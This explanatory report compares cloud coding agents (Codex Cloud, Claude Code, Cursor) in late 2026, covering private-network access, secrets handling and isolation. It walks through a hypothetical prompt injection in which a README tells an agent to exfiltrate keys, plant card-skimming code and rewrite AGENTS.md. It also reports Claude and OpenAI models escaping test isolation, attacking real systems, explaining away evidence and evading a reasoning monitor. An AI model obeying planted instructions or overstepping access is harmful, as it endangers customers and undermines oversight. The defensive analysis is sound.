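Network secrets solve one of the bank's problems from the earlier example. Codex can now fetch a different version of a package from a password-protected store halfway through a job, if it can reach the store. But CodeReport Global notes that the replacement works only for HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, on its usual port, 443. Most databases use their own protocols, so a database password generally has to be supplied as a variable that the agent can read.

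Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop*, an Italian report of 2 December, says Codex Cloud can also obtain temporary credentials through OIDC, as Ona's environments do.

Codex Cloud supports Tailscale for connecting to systems that aren't on the public internet. Tailscale's software joins computers in different places into one private network, called a tailnet. In early October, it was the only private-network service that Codex Cloud supported. OpenAI added the support without telling Tailscale, using the same product that every customer gets. According to Tailscale, one of its engineers asked colleagues whether they had worked with OpenAI on it, and nobody had.

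The user creates a key in Tailscale and adds it to the environment's settings. OpenAI says to make the key "reusable", so that each new task's virtual machine can join the network, and "ephemeral", so that Tailscale removes each machine after it goes offline. These instructions also show that cloud tasks run in virtual machines, which OpenAI had not specified when describing the earlier containers.

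The connection has quite a few limits:

- Ordinary web traffic works. Other TCP connections, the kind most databases use, have to go through a proxy. Many database programs can't use such a proxy without help, so the setup may need a small extra program to pass the traffic along.
- UDP, which some video and monitoring systems use, doesn't work, and neither does the `ping` command.
- The agent can reach only IPv4 addresses, or names that lead to them. MagicDNS, which lets people use short machine names on a tailnet, doesn't work.
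- Other machines can't connect to the agent's machine. If Codex is running a trial copy of a website, a colleague can't open it over the tailnet.
- SSH doesn't work, so Codex can't use it to log in to an internal server and read the logs.

The default access may be wider than customers expect. Many tailnets allow every machine to contact every other one, and Tailscale warns that Codex could then reach nearly everything. It recommends attaching a tag such as `tag:codex` to the key and writing rules for that tag. Without the tag, each machine gets the access of whoever created the key, who is probably an administrator. Tailscale also recommends setting an expiry date for the key and, on its more expensive plans, logging network traffic.

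### A change to the shop's website

Suppose the shop's website is a Node.js project that installs its packages with pnpm. One package, a price calculator the shop wrote, comes from a package store on the shop's tailnet.

On Monday the programmer selects the repository and Codex starts preparing the environment, but the installation fails because Codex can't reach the store. She creates a Tailscale key with the tag `tag:codex`, writes a rule that lets machines with that tag contact only the store, and adds the key to the environment. In the project's settings, she replaces the store's MagicDNS name with an ordinary DNS name that resolves to the store's IPv4 address.

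The store also requires a token, so she creates one that can download packages but not publish them, and saves it as a network secret. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's proxy fills in network secrets on requests that travel through Tailscale, so she needs to test it. If the proxy doesn't, she could let tagged machines download from the store without a token, since the Tailscale rule already limits who can reach it.

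Codex then runs four commands. `corepack enable` makes pnpm available, and `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` installs the exact package versions the project has recorded. `pnpm test` runs the tests, and `pnpm lint` checks the code for common mistakes. All four succeed. She reads the report, checks that Codex hasn't skipped any tests, and publishes the environment.

At half past five she asks Codex to fix the checkout page, which shows the wrong total after a customer removes a discount code. She tells it to change only the checkout code, add a new test, and not report that a check passed unless that check ran. Then she turns off her laptop.

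A new virtual machine starts from the published environment. Codex launches the website and its test database, opens the checkout page in a browser and reproduces the fault. (OpenAI had added the browser by early December. Before that, Codex would have had to rely on tests and other commands.) On the train home, the programmer sees on her phone that Codex plans to change the price calculator package too. Other projects use it, so she tells Codex to leave it alone. Codex corrects the checkout code instead, runs the tests and tries the page again.

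The next morning she opens the same task on an office computer and reads the changed lines. Codex has also updated two packages unrelated to the fault. She asks it to undo those updates, which is quick because the files are as Codex left them. Codex then opens a pull request, which a colleague approves. Later tasks will include the fix once OpenAI has refreshed the environment's copy of the repository, which it can do in the background without downloading all the packages again.

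The bank's three-day upgrade would be harder. If the bank uses or adopts Tailscale, Codex could reach the package store and try several versions of a package. The files should survive the 16-hour wait for the security team, although OpenAI hasn't promised how long it will keep them. The nine hours of tests are less certain to work, because they need a steady connection to the database through the proxy and OpenAI hasn't said how long one command can run. The connection would probably also need a password that the agent can read. The payment service's code would be on OpenAI's machines, too. The bank's rules may forbid this, in which case it would still need a machine of its own.

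### Changes and complaints up to December

The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported on 25 November, in *ChatGPT網頁版整合新版Codex！不用GitHub也能直接開發程式* (2026), that users with a default cloud environment no longer had to connect to GitHub and could start a project from scratch. According to Punto Informatico, the option is available on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. It makes Codex Cloud much easier to try, but a beginner's saved task may then hold the only copy of her program, and OpenAI has published no deadline for moving it elsewhere.

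In May, OpenAI told companies that keep their code outside GitHub's ordinary cloud service to build their own workflows. By December, Codex Cloud worked with GitLab, a rival to GitHub, and with GitHub Enterprise Cloud. It was also eligible for work covered by HIPAA, the American law on health data, if the customer had a suitable contract with OpenAI.

Programmers can now connect their own editor or terminal to the cloud machine through SSH, once the option is enabled. They can then take over when the agent gets stuck, instead of describing each correction in a message. SSH access seems to be separate from the Tailscale connection, and nothing in Punto Informatico's report suggests that SSH now works over a tailnet.

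The same report gives two measurements that OpenAI had posted on X. The average time to connect to a cloud environment fell from 2.54 to 1.52 seconds, which makes no difference to an overnight job. In launch week, the average active conversation in the cloud used 0.8 times as many tokens per day as one on a user's own computer. By December, it used 3.7 times as many.

Punto Informatico infers from this that conversations in the cloud do much more work. They probably do, and the figure is consistent with people sending their longer jobs there. But browser use may account for part of the rise, since an agent that looks at screenshots can use a lot of tokens. The mix of customers may also have changed as more companies got access. The ratio doesn't show how many people used the cloud or how often its tasks succeeded.

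Public accounts from users are scarce. One of the two early replies to VeitB's post was mostly praise. The other asked OpenAI to connect the command-line tool, the cloud and the phone app properly, so that users wouldn't have to hand work over from one to another.

In *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) says he tried to build a small photo tool with Codex Cloud from his phone on the morning of the conference, ran into problems and switched to the web version of Claude Code. He doesn't say what went wrong, and he was probably using the old service, because he posted this before the keynote began.

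OpenAI also runs Codex in the cloud for its own engineering. In November, it described its Performance Factory, a system that finds and fixes whatever is making ChatGPT slow. One part assigns the work, Codex does it in the cloud, and another part wakes the agent when something changes. Waking the agent this way would suit the bank's upgrade, where Codex has nothing to do until the security team replies. It isn't clear whether customers can set this up in Codex Cloud.

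### Whether Codex Cloud uses Ona's technology

OpenAI announced Codex Cloud seven weeks after it closed the Ona purchase, and the product does much of what OpenAI said in June it wanted Ona for. *OpenAI Acquires Ona* (2026), an article published on Daniel Vaughan's website three days after the deal was announced, predicted a product like this. It expected users to start work locally, hand it to a persistent cloud environment and watch it from any device. The article also included made-up commands for creating such an environment, which it labelled as speculative.

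That prediction drew on the same announcement as everyone else's, so it isn't evidence about who built the product. No known public statement by OpenAI or former Ona staff connects the product to Ona. VeitB's launch post doesn't mention Ona.

The products have much in common. Ona's agent could already write and test a project's setup, and Ona gave each task a new machine that could start from a saved disk. But saved setups and separate machines were common by then, including in the old Codex service and Claude Code.

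However, Codex Cloud uses an install script and a start skill instead of Ona's `devcontainer.json` and `automations.yml`. More importantly, it runs on OpenAI's machines and has no public equivalent of Ona's runner, the main thing Ona had that OpenAI lacked. If it offered one, the case for a link would be much stronger.

Seven weeks is also very little time to move a service for millions of users onto another company's software. Ona's engineers could have given advice, fixed faults or contributed smaller pieces in that time, but outsiders couldn't tell. They had almost four months before the December report, which makes them more plausible contributors to later additions such as SSH and OIDC. Ona's environments already supported both, but so do many other cloud products, and OpenAI hasn't said who added them to Codex Cloud.

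## What an isolated environment protects against, and what it does not

In June, OpenAI said that Ona supplied "secure, persistent environments where agents can access the tools, systems, and context they need". It did not say what the environments were secure against. Isolation protects systems by keeping agents away from them, but OpenAI also promised agents access to the systems they need. It added that companies would gain control "without limiting what Codex can accomplish", which is hard to believe because most available protections work by limiting the agent.

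### Four dangers

An agent working on the shop's software could do harm in four ways:

- Damage to the user's own machine: the agent deletes the programmer's personal files while clearing out old code.
- Theft of credentials: an attacker gets a password or key from the environment and uses it elsewhere.
- Data sent outside: the shop's code or customer records leave the company, even though nobody has stolen a key.
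- Harmful actions with legitimate access: the agent uses a permission it is supposed to have, for example to delete orders from a database it was asked to tidy.

| Danger | Isolation | Scoped credentials | Network secrets | Logging | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the user's own machine | Prevents most of it | No help | No help | Helps explain it | Helps if the agent asks first |
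| Theft of credentials | Protects only those kept outside the environment | Limit what a thief can do | Prevent most theft of the keys they cover | Can show which key to cancel | Little help |
| Data sent outside | Helps only with network limits | Limit what the agent can read | Little help | Can show what left | Helps if the agent asks first |
| Harmful actions with legitimate access | Little help | Limit the possible actions | Little help | Helps people undo the harm | Main protection |

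A virtual machine can protect the laptop completely, but if it has open internet access, an agent inside it can still send the shop's customer list to anyone. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* guide therefore advises developers who use the Agents API to isolate the machine and allow outgoing traffic only to approved destinations.

Those network rules don't cover every outside tool. Some tools connect from the customer's environment, where the customer's firewall can block them, but OpenAI's servers contact others directly. If the bank connects a tool that OpenAI's servers contact, the agent can pass data to that tool without going through the bank's firewall.

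People can review an action before or after Codex takes it. OpenAI separates the sandbox, which limits what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. Reading the changed lines afterwards can catch a fault in the checkout page, but it can't stop a command that has already sent data out. It may also catch malicious software from the internet and code whose licence the company can't accept, two other risks that OpenAI's *Agent internet access* mentions.

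In early June, OpenAI listed audit logs as a feature of its Enterprise and Education plans, so a small customer probably had to rely on the record of each task instead.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published a month before the Ona announcement, was more precise. It said security teams must govern what agents can access, which systems they can interact with, when a person must approve an action, and what records explain their behaviour. Ona's protection for the user's own machine can fairly be called "secure". Whether the word also fits its protection against the other three dangers depends on how the customer handles those four matters.

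### A planted instruction in a project file

Suppose the shop asks an agent to update its checkout page. The job requires write access only to the website's repository. An attacker has put instructions in a README file there to send any keys the agent finds to an outside address and to add code that copies customers' card numbers. Models often ignore such instructions, but suppose this one follows them, and the network settings let it reach the address.

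If the agent has the programmer's own key, which can write to all 60 of the shop's repositories, the attacker can now copy or change any of them from another computer. Deleting the agent's environment doesn't stop this, because the key works until someone cancels it. The attacker could do all this without breaking the isolation, because the attack needed only a key the agent could read and an open connection.

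A key that works only for the website's repository and expires after an hour would protect the other 59 repositories. The attacker could still copy or change the website's code during that hour.

With a network secret, the attacker gets nothing that works elsewhere. The agent can still write to the repository, because the proxy adds the real key to harmful requests as well as useful ones. If the real key is the programmer's broad one, the agent could change all 60 repositories before the session ends. The shop should therefore give the proxy the scoped key, so that the harm is limited to one repository and the key is very hard to steal.

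In all three cases, the agent can still add the code that copies card numbers, because changing the checkout page is its job. The shop's best protection is to require a colleague to approve every change before it reaches the live website, and to make sure the agent's key can't override that rule. The colleague then has to notice a few bad lines, perhaps among hundreds. Many companies also automatically test each proposed change, sometimes with other credentials available, so the planted code could run before anyone reads it.

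OpenAI warns that storing a password in a secrets manager doesn't protect it if the manager copies it into the environment. Ona's stored secrets had this weakness, so Codex Cloud now offers better protection against theft for services that work with network secrets.

### Why long jobs are riskier

An agent that works longer has more chances to do something wrong. If each step had a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful mistake, a job of 20 steps would have about a 2% chance of at least one, and a job of 2,000 steps about 86%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but real ones aren't, because an agent may notice an early error and correct it, or build a day's work on it.

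OpenAI has seen such problems in its own use of a model trained for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused employees' access to the model after failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then began monitoring whole sessions, because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. The trade news site IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model retained instructions less reliably in long runs, and that OpenAI changed its training to reduce the problem. For the bank, a lost instruction could be Monday's order not to use a particular package.

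A persistent environment can also preserve a bad instruction. Suppose the attacker's README tells the agent to add a line to AGENTS.md, the project's instructions for coding agents, saying that changes to the checkout page need no tests. If the programmer returns to the same task on Wednesday, the line will still be there, and the agent may treat it as the team's rule. If a colleague merges the line or publishes it with the setup, agents working on later tasks will read it too.

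Ona discards an environment when its task is done, so an attacker's changes left in that environment do not carry over to the next task. This practice improves security as well as keeping environments consistent. OpenAI used "secure" and "persistent" together in June, but the longer an environment keeps its state, the longer an attacker's changes can last.

Long jobs also run when nobody is watching. If Codex needs approval at two in the morning, it has to wait until the engineer wakes up. She can avoid the delay by choosing a policy where Codex never requests approval. OpenAI's automatic review also avoids the wait and may catch obvious dangers, but the reviewing model can make mistakes too.

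### Two failures of isolation in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in the autumn of 2026 that isolation had failed in their own research or testing. Neither report concerned Ona or customers' Codex environments.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a fictional target. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test systems connected. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the systems had been isolated as intended.

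It also blames the models, for recklessness and for explaining away evidence that the internet was real. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because it could reach the company from the test network. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Another, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on until the evidence was unmistakable.

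A bank should therefore tell its agent which systems are off limits and also block its access to them. An agent may assume that it is allowed to use a system because it can reach it, which is another reason to narrow the default access that Tailscale warns about.

These tests don't show how often customers' agents will misbehave. The models were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic found that the automatic checks in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning was persuasive. Other companies that use one model to supervise another could have the same problem.

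In July, one of OpenAI's research models got past the controls on a security test and into another company's systems. On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

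OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out new rules under which frontier models train without an internet connection, behind several separate barriers, so that one failure shouldn't be enough to let a model out. OpenAI keeps using its strongest models to look for weaknesses in those barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails.

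Customers don't face quite the same risk as OpenAI does when it trains a model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. However, OpenAI can cut a model in training off from the internet, while a customer's agent often needs some access to do its job. A new model also needs access once OpenAI's own employees start using it for real work. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and that OpenAI therefore relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, automatic checks and monitoring.

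Customer-controlled execution does let the bank disconnect or shut down its own machine without waiting for OpenAI, though the bank can't recover data that has already left the machine.

### Whether the cloud is still safer than a laptop

A managed cloud environment is usually safer than running an agent on a laptop, mainly because the agent can reach less. PromptArmor, a security company, found that the Codex desktop app could read any file on the user's computer even in its default and most restrictive mode. That might include tax returns and keys for unrelated projects. Codex Cloud could read only the code files it received at the start. PromptArmor made this comparison before the September relaunch. An environment today may also contain test data or connect to a private network, but the programmer has to add those things, whereas her laptop already holds many private files.

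The cloud also makes it easier to recover when a task goes wrong. The shop can delete the task's workspace and create a new one from the saved setup, while cleaning a laptop may take a day. Administrators can apply one set of network rules to all cloud tasks. They can manage Codex's settings on laptops too, but each laptop may have different software and credentials.

A laptop still has some protection, because Codex enforces the file and network limits that Bolin describes in *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026). Under the usual settings, an agent that finds a key on the laptop needs permission before a command can send the key to another machine. Someone working at the laptop is also more likely to notice odd behaviour than someone who has gone home. These advantages disappear if the user switches the limits off or approves every request without reading it.

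No public figures compare how often agents cause harm on laptops and in the cloud, so the case for the cloud rests on what the agent can reach. That case is strongest for preventing damage to the user's own machine and theft of unrelated credentials. It is much weaker for preventing harmful actions that use legitimate access, since an agent with permission to delete the shop's orders can delete them from either place. A badly configured machine inside the bank's private network could even be more dangerous than an engineer's laptop, if it can reach payment systems that the laptop can't.

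## Codex, Claude Code and Cursor compared, to December 2026

On 7 August 2026, three days before OpenAI completed its acquisition of Ona, Anthropic began letting companies run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines. Cursor's agents already ran on remote virtual machines when SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August.

### From the terminal to the cloud

Claude Code launched in February 2025 as a command-line tool, two months before the Codex CLI. OpenAI was first to offer a cloud version of its agent, in May 2025, and Anthropic followed five months later. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025) announced the service on 20 October as a research preview for individual customers on the Pro and Max plans. Customers connected a GitHub repository in the browser and described a task, and Claude worked on it in a sandbox on Anthropic's machines. They could send corrections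 while Claude worked, which Codex's cloud service hadn't allowed at launch.

In *Claude Code for web*, Willison (2025) called the product Anthropic's answer to Codex Cloud and Google's similar agent, Jules. He had used it the weekend before the launch and thought the early results were very promising.

The service stayed in preview for eleven months. Anthropic's documentation still called it a research preview in July 2026 but no longer did in December. Anthropic announced general availability in a note it added to the launch post. The note is dated 23 September, six days before OpenAI presented the new Codex Cloud. Anthropic now calls the product "cloud sessions".

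### Inside a Claude Code cloud session

Each Claude Code cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the repository. In July the machine had about four virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's largest hosted sandbox for the Agents API has the same number of processors and amount of memory. Anthropic charges nothing extra for the machine, but the session counts towards the user's plan limits.

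The user controls the machine through a saved configuration, which Anthropic calls an environment. One of its settings is the network access level. In July there were four:

- None blocks all outgoing connections through the session's network.
- Trusted, the default, allows package registries, GitHub and a long list of other development sites.
- Custom allows only the sites the user lists, with or without the default ones.
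- Full allows any site.

By December, Anthropic called the default level "Limited".

The default list was broad. In July it included every address ending in `amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage, so it would not have stopped an agent following a planted instruction from uploading the shop's code to an attacker's account. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns customers against a much narrower rule that covers Amazon's storage in a single region. A team with sensitive code would be safer with Custom and a short list.

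The access level doesn't control all traffic. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as a project tracker, send their data through Anthropic's servers. Even when the level is set to None, Claude Code can contact Anthropic's API, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the machine that way.

GitHub traffic also takes a separate route, which in this case helps the customer. The machine holds only a limited credential, and a proxy outside the machine checks it and exchanges it for the real one. Claude can push changes only to the branch it is working on, and its GitHub requests can reach only the repositories the user attached to the session. In the earlier example of the planted README, the repository limit would protect the shop's other 59 repositories without anyone creating a special key.

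#### Setup scripts and the seven-day cache

A setup script installs whatever the standard machine lacks. It runs with administrator rights before Claude Code starts, and if it ends with an error, the session doesn't start. Anthropic then saves a snapshot of the disk, and later sessions begin from that snapshot instead of running the script again. The snapshot includes packages and downloaded Docker images but no running programs, so Claude has to restart a test database in every session.

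Anthropic rebuilds Claude Code's snapshot after about seven days, or sooner if someone changes the setup script or the allowed sites. The old Codex cache lasted 12 hours at most. But Anthropic saves a snapshot only if the script finishes in roughly five minutes. The programmer who complained that Codex repeated a 13-minute setup would have had to run some installations in parallel or in the background to benefit from Claude Code's cache.

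A team can put a "hook" in the repository to run commands such as `npm install` at every start. Hooks slow down each start, and they run on laptops as well as in the cloud unless the script checks where it is running.

#### Secrets

In July Anthropic told users not to put keys in an environment, because the service had no dedicated store for secrets and anyone who used the environment could read its variables. Users who needed packages from a password-protected registry had to accept that risk or do without them. By November the service had network secrets, as Codex Cloud did, and the two companies had fixed the same weakness within a few months of each other.

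#### What happens overnight

The bank's three-day upgrade would run into a problem on the first morning, because Anthropic's machine can't reach the bank's package store. To fix this, the bank could give the store a public address, add that address to the Custom list and save the token as a network secret.

The 16-hour wait for the security team is riskier because Anthropic may reclaim the idle machine. The engineer would get her conversation back on a fresh machine, but she should have Claude push its edits to a branch on Monday evening to protect them. If the nine hours of tests are still running in the background when Anthropic reclaims the machine, they stop, and she has to ask Claude to rerun them. A session also counts as idle while it waits for her to approve a connector's action.

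Anthropic offers "auto-fix" for waits that end with a comment on GitHub. Once a user switches it on for a pull request, Claude is notified whenever an automatic check fails or a reviewer comments. It pushes a correction if the answer is clear and asks the user if it isn't. If the bank's database team objected to the new table in a comment, Claude could start on the change while the engineer was at lunch. Claude's replies appear under the engineer's GitHub account with a label, and Anthropic warns that they can trigger other automation. A team whose systems deploy software in response to comments should check for this before switching auto-fix on.

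#### Moving between the laptop and the cloud

A programmer can start a cloud session from her terminal with `claude --cloud`. The session normally copies the branch from GitHub, so it lacks any commits she hasn't pushed. If the repository isn't connected to GitHub, Claude Code uploads a copy of up to 100 MB from her disk. The `--teleport` option copies a cloud session's conversation into her terminal. She can't send an existing terminal conversation to the cloud, but the desktop app can send its own local sessions there.

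Anthropic excludes organisations from Claude Code's hosted sessions if they have Zero Data Retention, its configuration for American health data, or their own encryption keys. Customers can use Codex Cloud with health data under a suitable contract. Claude Code's hosted sessions also require GitHub for cloning and pull requests, while Codex Cloud works with GitLab too.

### Anthropic's agents on a customer's own machines

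Anthropic has two ways to run an agent's commands inside a company's network. They suit different customers and divide the work between Anthropic and the company differently.

The older one belongs to Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers who want to build their own agents. Anthropic's *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), the Italian page for the launch, gives the date as 8 April 2026. The service does much the same job as OpenAI's Agents API, which came out five months later. Anthropic runs the harness and provides the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a developer can reconstruct a whole run. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* gives the price as the usual token charges plus $0.08 per hour of active session time, so twelve active hours would add $0.96 to the bank's bill.

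In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced self-hosted sandboxes in public beta. The customer runs a program called a worker, which fetches jobs from a queue at Anthropic. Claude runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and requests commands, and the worker runs them and sends back the results. OpenAI's executor instead keeps a connection open to receive commands, but both designs need only outgoing connections from the customer's network. Both companies also issue a separate key for the machine that runs the commands and tell customers to keep their main API key off it.

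The May release also included a preview of "tunnels". A small gateway inside the customer's network makes one outgoing connection to Anthropic, and agents can use internal tools through that connection. The bank could leave the sandbox at Anthropic and offer the agent a single tool, such as the one that counts payments with no currency. The agent would then have far less access than if it ran on a machine on the same network as the database.

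The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* objected that Anthropic kept some control because the software directing the agent stayed on its servers. By November, Anthropic had also documented a version in which the customer runs the whole Managed Agents service. Only that version is eligible for Zero Data Retention, which OpenAI doesn't offer for its Agents API.

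#### Claude Code inside the company

Claude Code gained a self-hosted environment feature on 7 August, according to *Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives* (Kazue, 2026). Late in the year it was still in public beta for the Team and Enterprise plans, and it is off until an organisation enables it.

The programmer chooses an environment from a menu that lists Anthropic's machines and the company's own. If she picks the company's, Anthropic puts the session in a queue, and a program on one of the company's machines claims it. Anthropic calls this program a runner, as Ona does. The runner copies the repository and starts Claude Code on that machine, so the harness runs inside the company, unlike in the May version of Managed Agents.

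Each runner serves one person at a time. By default, it shuts down when that person's sessions end, so the company's own system can restart it with a clean disk for somebody else. If a runner fails, its claim on the session lapses after about a minute, and Anthropic later offers the session to another runner.

The bank's upgrade would go much better on the runner than on Anthropic's machines, because the runner can reach the package store and the test database. But network secrets don't work in these environments, so the bank has to supply the database password itself and decide whether the agent can read it.

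The conversation still goes to Anthropic, just as it goes to OpenAI with OpenAI's self-hosted sandboxes. Even if the bank sends its model requests to Amazon or Google, Anthropic stores the conversation so that the programmer can continue on another device. Ona's Amazon runner keeps the conversation in the customer's own account. Codex on Ona would therefore suit a bank better if its main concern is who holds the record of the work.

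It would also have less to build. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* strongly recommends Anthropic's hosting for most enterprises and tells the others to assign engineers to setup and maintenance. Those enterprises have to build the machine image, update the runners and control the network. Anthropic supplies an optional program that starts runners when sessions are waiting, which covers part of what Ona sold.

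### Cursor's cloud agents

Cursor's cloud agents work even when the editor is closed. They run in isolated virtual machines that Cursor rents from Amazon. Coder pointed out in its appeal to OpenAI that companies could also run the agents on their own machines.

Cursor says companies don't need to do that just to reach private systems. An agent on Cursor's machines can join a customer's network through Tailscale, as Codex can, or through a similar service from Cloudflare. To reach a database, the customer runs a small program beside the agent to accept the connection locally and forward it. Enterprise customers can use Amazon's private links to reach code hosts and package stores.

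Cursor is unusually clear about how long it keeps data. It saves a copy of the disk from each agent's machine and deletes the copy after 90 consecutive days without use. It keeps conversations indefinitely unless a company sets a limit. Neither the bank's 16-hour wait nor a month-long one would be a problem. However, customers can't delete a saved disk on demand. If the bank's tests had written real payment records to the disk, the bank would have to leave it unused for 90 days to have them deleted.

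Cursor's default settings are looser than its rivals'. Its agents have full internet access and run every command without asking for approval. Cursor warns that an attacker could exploit this to make an agent upload code elsewhere. Teams can restrict agents to an approved list of sites, and Enterprise administrators can lock that choice for everyone. In July, Anthropic offered administrators no way to add allowed sites to every member's environments.

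Cursor replaces a "runtime secret" with a placeholder in the conversation, command results and commits, but programs on the machine still get the real value as an environment variable. A malicious package could read it and send it out without the model seeing this happen. Network secrets prevent that for the services they cover. Cursor also has "build secrets", which exist only while the machine's image is being built, and supports short-lived OIDC tokens, which it prefers to stored keys for cloud accounts.

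### The products side by side

The entries for Cursor, which SpaceX has since renamed Grok Build, are based on its September documentation, except those about its models. The rest describe late 2026.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor (Grok Build) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the environment | OpenAI; the customer's Amazon or Google account through Ona | Anthropic; the customer's own machines, in public beta | Cursor, on Amazon's cloud; the customer's own machines |
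| What persists | Edits, installed tools and conversation within a task; OpenAI publishes no time limit | Files while the machine is paused; the conversation after Anthropic reclaims it | Disk until 90 days without use; conversation indefinitely by default |
| Private-network access | Tailscale, with limits; direct access from an Ona runner | Direct access from a self-hosted environment | Tailscale, Cloudflare Tunnel; Amazon private links for some Enterprise uses |
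| Handling of secrets | Network secrets and OIDC; the agent can read ordinary variables | Network secrets on Anthropic's machines only; the agent can read ordinary variables | Values hidden from the conversation but readable by programs; build secrets; OIDC |
| Choice of models | OpenAI's in the cloud; the open-source harness supports others | Claude, from Anthropic, Amazon or Google depending on where it runs | Several suppliers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 family |
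| Availability | Plus, Pro, Business, Healthcare, Education and Enterprise; Ona's dashboard sessions need its Enterprise plan | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team, and some Enterprise seats; own machines on Team and Enterprise | Individuals and teams; some controls for Enterprise only |

These differences hardly matter for an ordinary repository on GitHub, and the shop could fix its discount test with any of the three. The differences do matter to the bank. Hosting probably matters most, because it determines whether the agent can reach the test database without a workaround.

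### How an owner affects the choice of models

Cursor's main advantage over Codex and Claude Code was that it didn't depend on one company's models. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, writes that developers chose it partly because it felt neutral. SpaceX, which bought Cursor for $60 billion, also owns xAI and its Grok models, so Cursor's neutrality was in doubt once the sale closed.

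Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI distrusted Elon Musk's companies because Twitter had broken a contract after he bought the company, and because he had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The editor, now called Grok Build, offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra, the one OpenAI had been most careful about in August. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX uses its models and their output, and credited technical progress by both companies.

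Neither company has published the terms. OpenAI was probably worried that xAI might train Grok on answers from GPT models, and a restriction on the use of output would address that. Money may also have mattered, because a supplier that cuts off a large coding tool loses the revenue and may send the tool's users to another supplier's models.

Anthropic treated Ona differently from Cursor. It moved to end Ona's access to Claude before the sale closed, and no public agreement has restored what Ona's customers lost. Ona was a much smaller customer than Cursor, so Anthropic had less to lose. Ona's buyer, OpenAI, was also Anthropic's most direct competitor in coding agents, although SpaceX competes in the same business. The Cursor case shows that a tool can keep its supply of models after a supplier's rival buys it, but a small tool has less bargaining power.

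Constantin notes that even under the August plan, Cursor's users could also have kept using OpenAI's models with their own API keys at standard prices. Any company can do the same, and those that depend on a particular model are safer with their own contract for it than with access bundled into an editor.

In December 2025 Anthropic acquired Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript and installs its packages, and that Claude Code already depended on. OpenAI later bought Astral, which makes similar tools for Python. Despite owning Bun, Anthropic was still warning in July 2026 that the tool had trouble downloading packages through the security proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions.

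Bun also differs from Cursor and Ona in that it doesn't select between AI models, so its users didn't lose a supplier when it was bought.

### Users, revenue and market share

The companies publish different measures of success, and the best-known ones date from before OpenAI owned Ona. In June 2026, OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users. Anthropic tends to report revenue. When it bought Bun, it said Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve), and in February 2026 it put the figure at more than $2.5 billion.

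A user count can't be converted into run-rate revenue, or the reverse. Many people get Codex as part of a ChatGPT subscription they would have bought anyway, and some companies pay by the token, so OpenAI's revenue from Codex can't be estimated by assuming that each of its 5 million users paid $20 a month, which would come to $1.2 billion a year. The two figures are also from dates four months apart, in a year when Codex was growing very fast. Run-rate revenue is projected from a good month, so it isn't what Anthropic collected over a year.

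Surveys of businesses avoid some of these problems but have others. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's models accounted for 54% of companies' spending on models for coding, compared with 21% for OpenAI's. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the estimate isn't independent. It also covers models rather than agents, so a programmer who used Claude inside Cursor added to Anthropic's share without using Claude Code.

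Still, both the revenue and the survey indicate that businesses were spending heavily on Claude for programming before the Ona deal, and Curry came to the same view when reporting the deal. OpenAI had good reason to want a product that would appeal to those businesses. These figures are too old to show whether Ona has since won any of that business.

### Whether OpenAI was catching up

OpenAI had a cloud coding agent five months before Anthropic did, but Anthropic was later the first of the two to have a hosted service for building agents, also by five months. In May 2026, the month before OpenAI announced that it would buy Ona, Anthropic let developers run that service's commands on their own machines.

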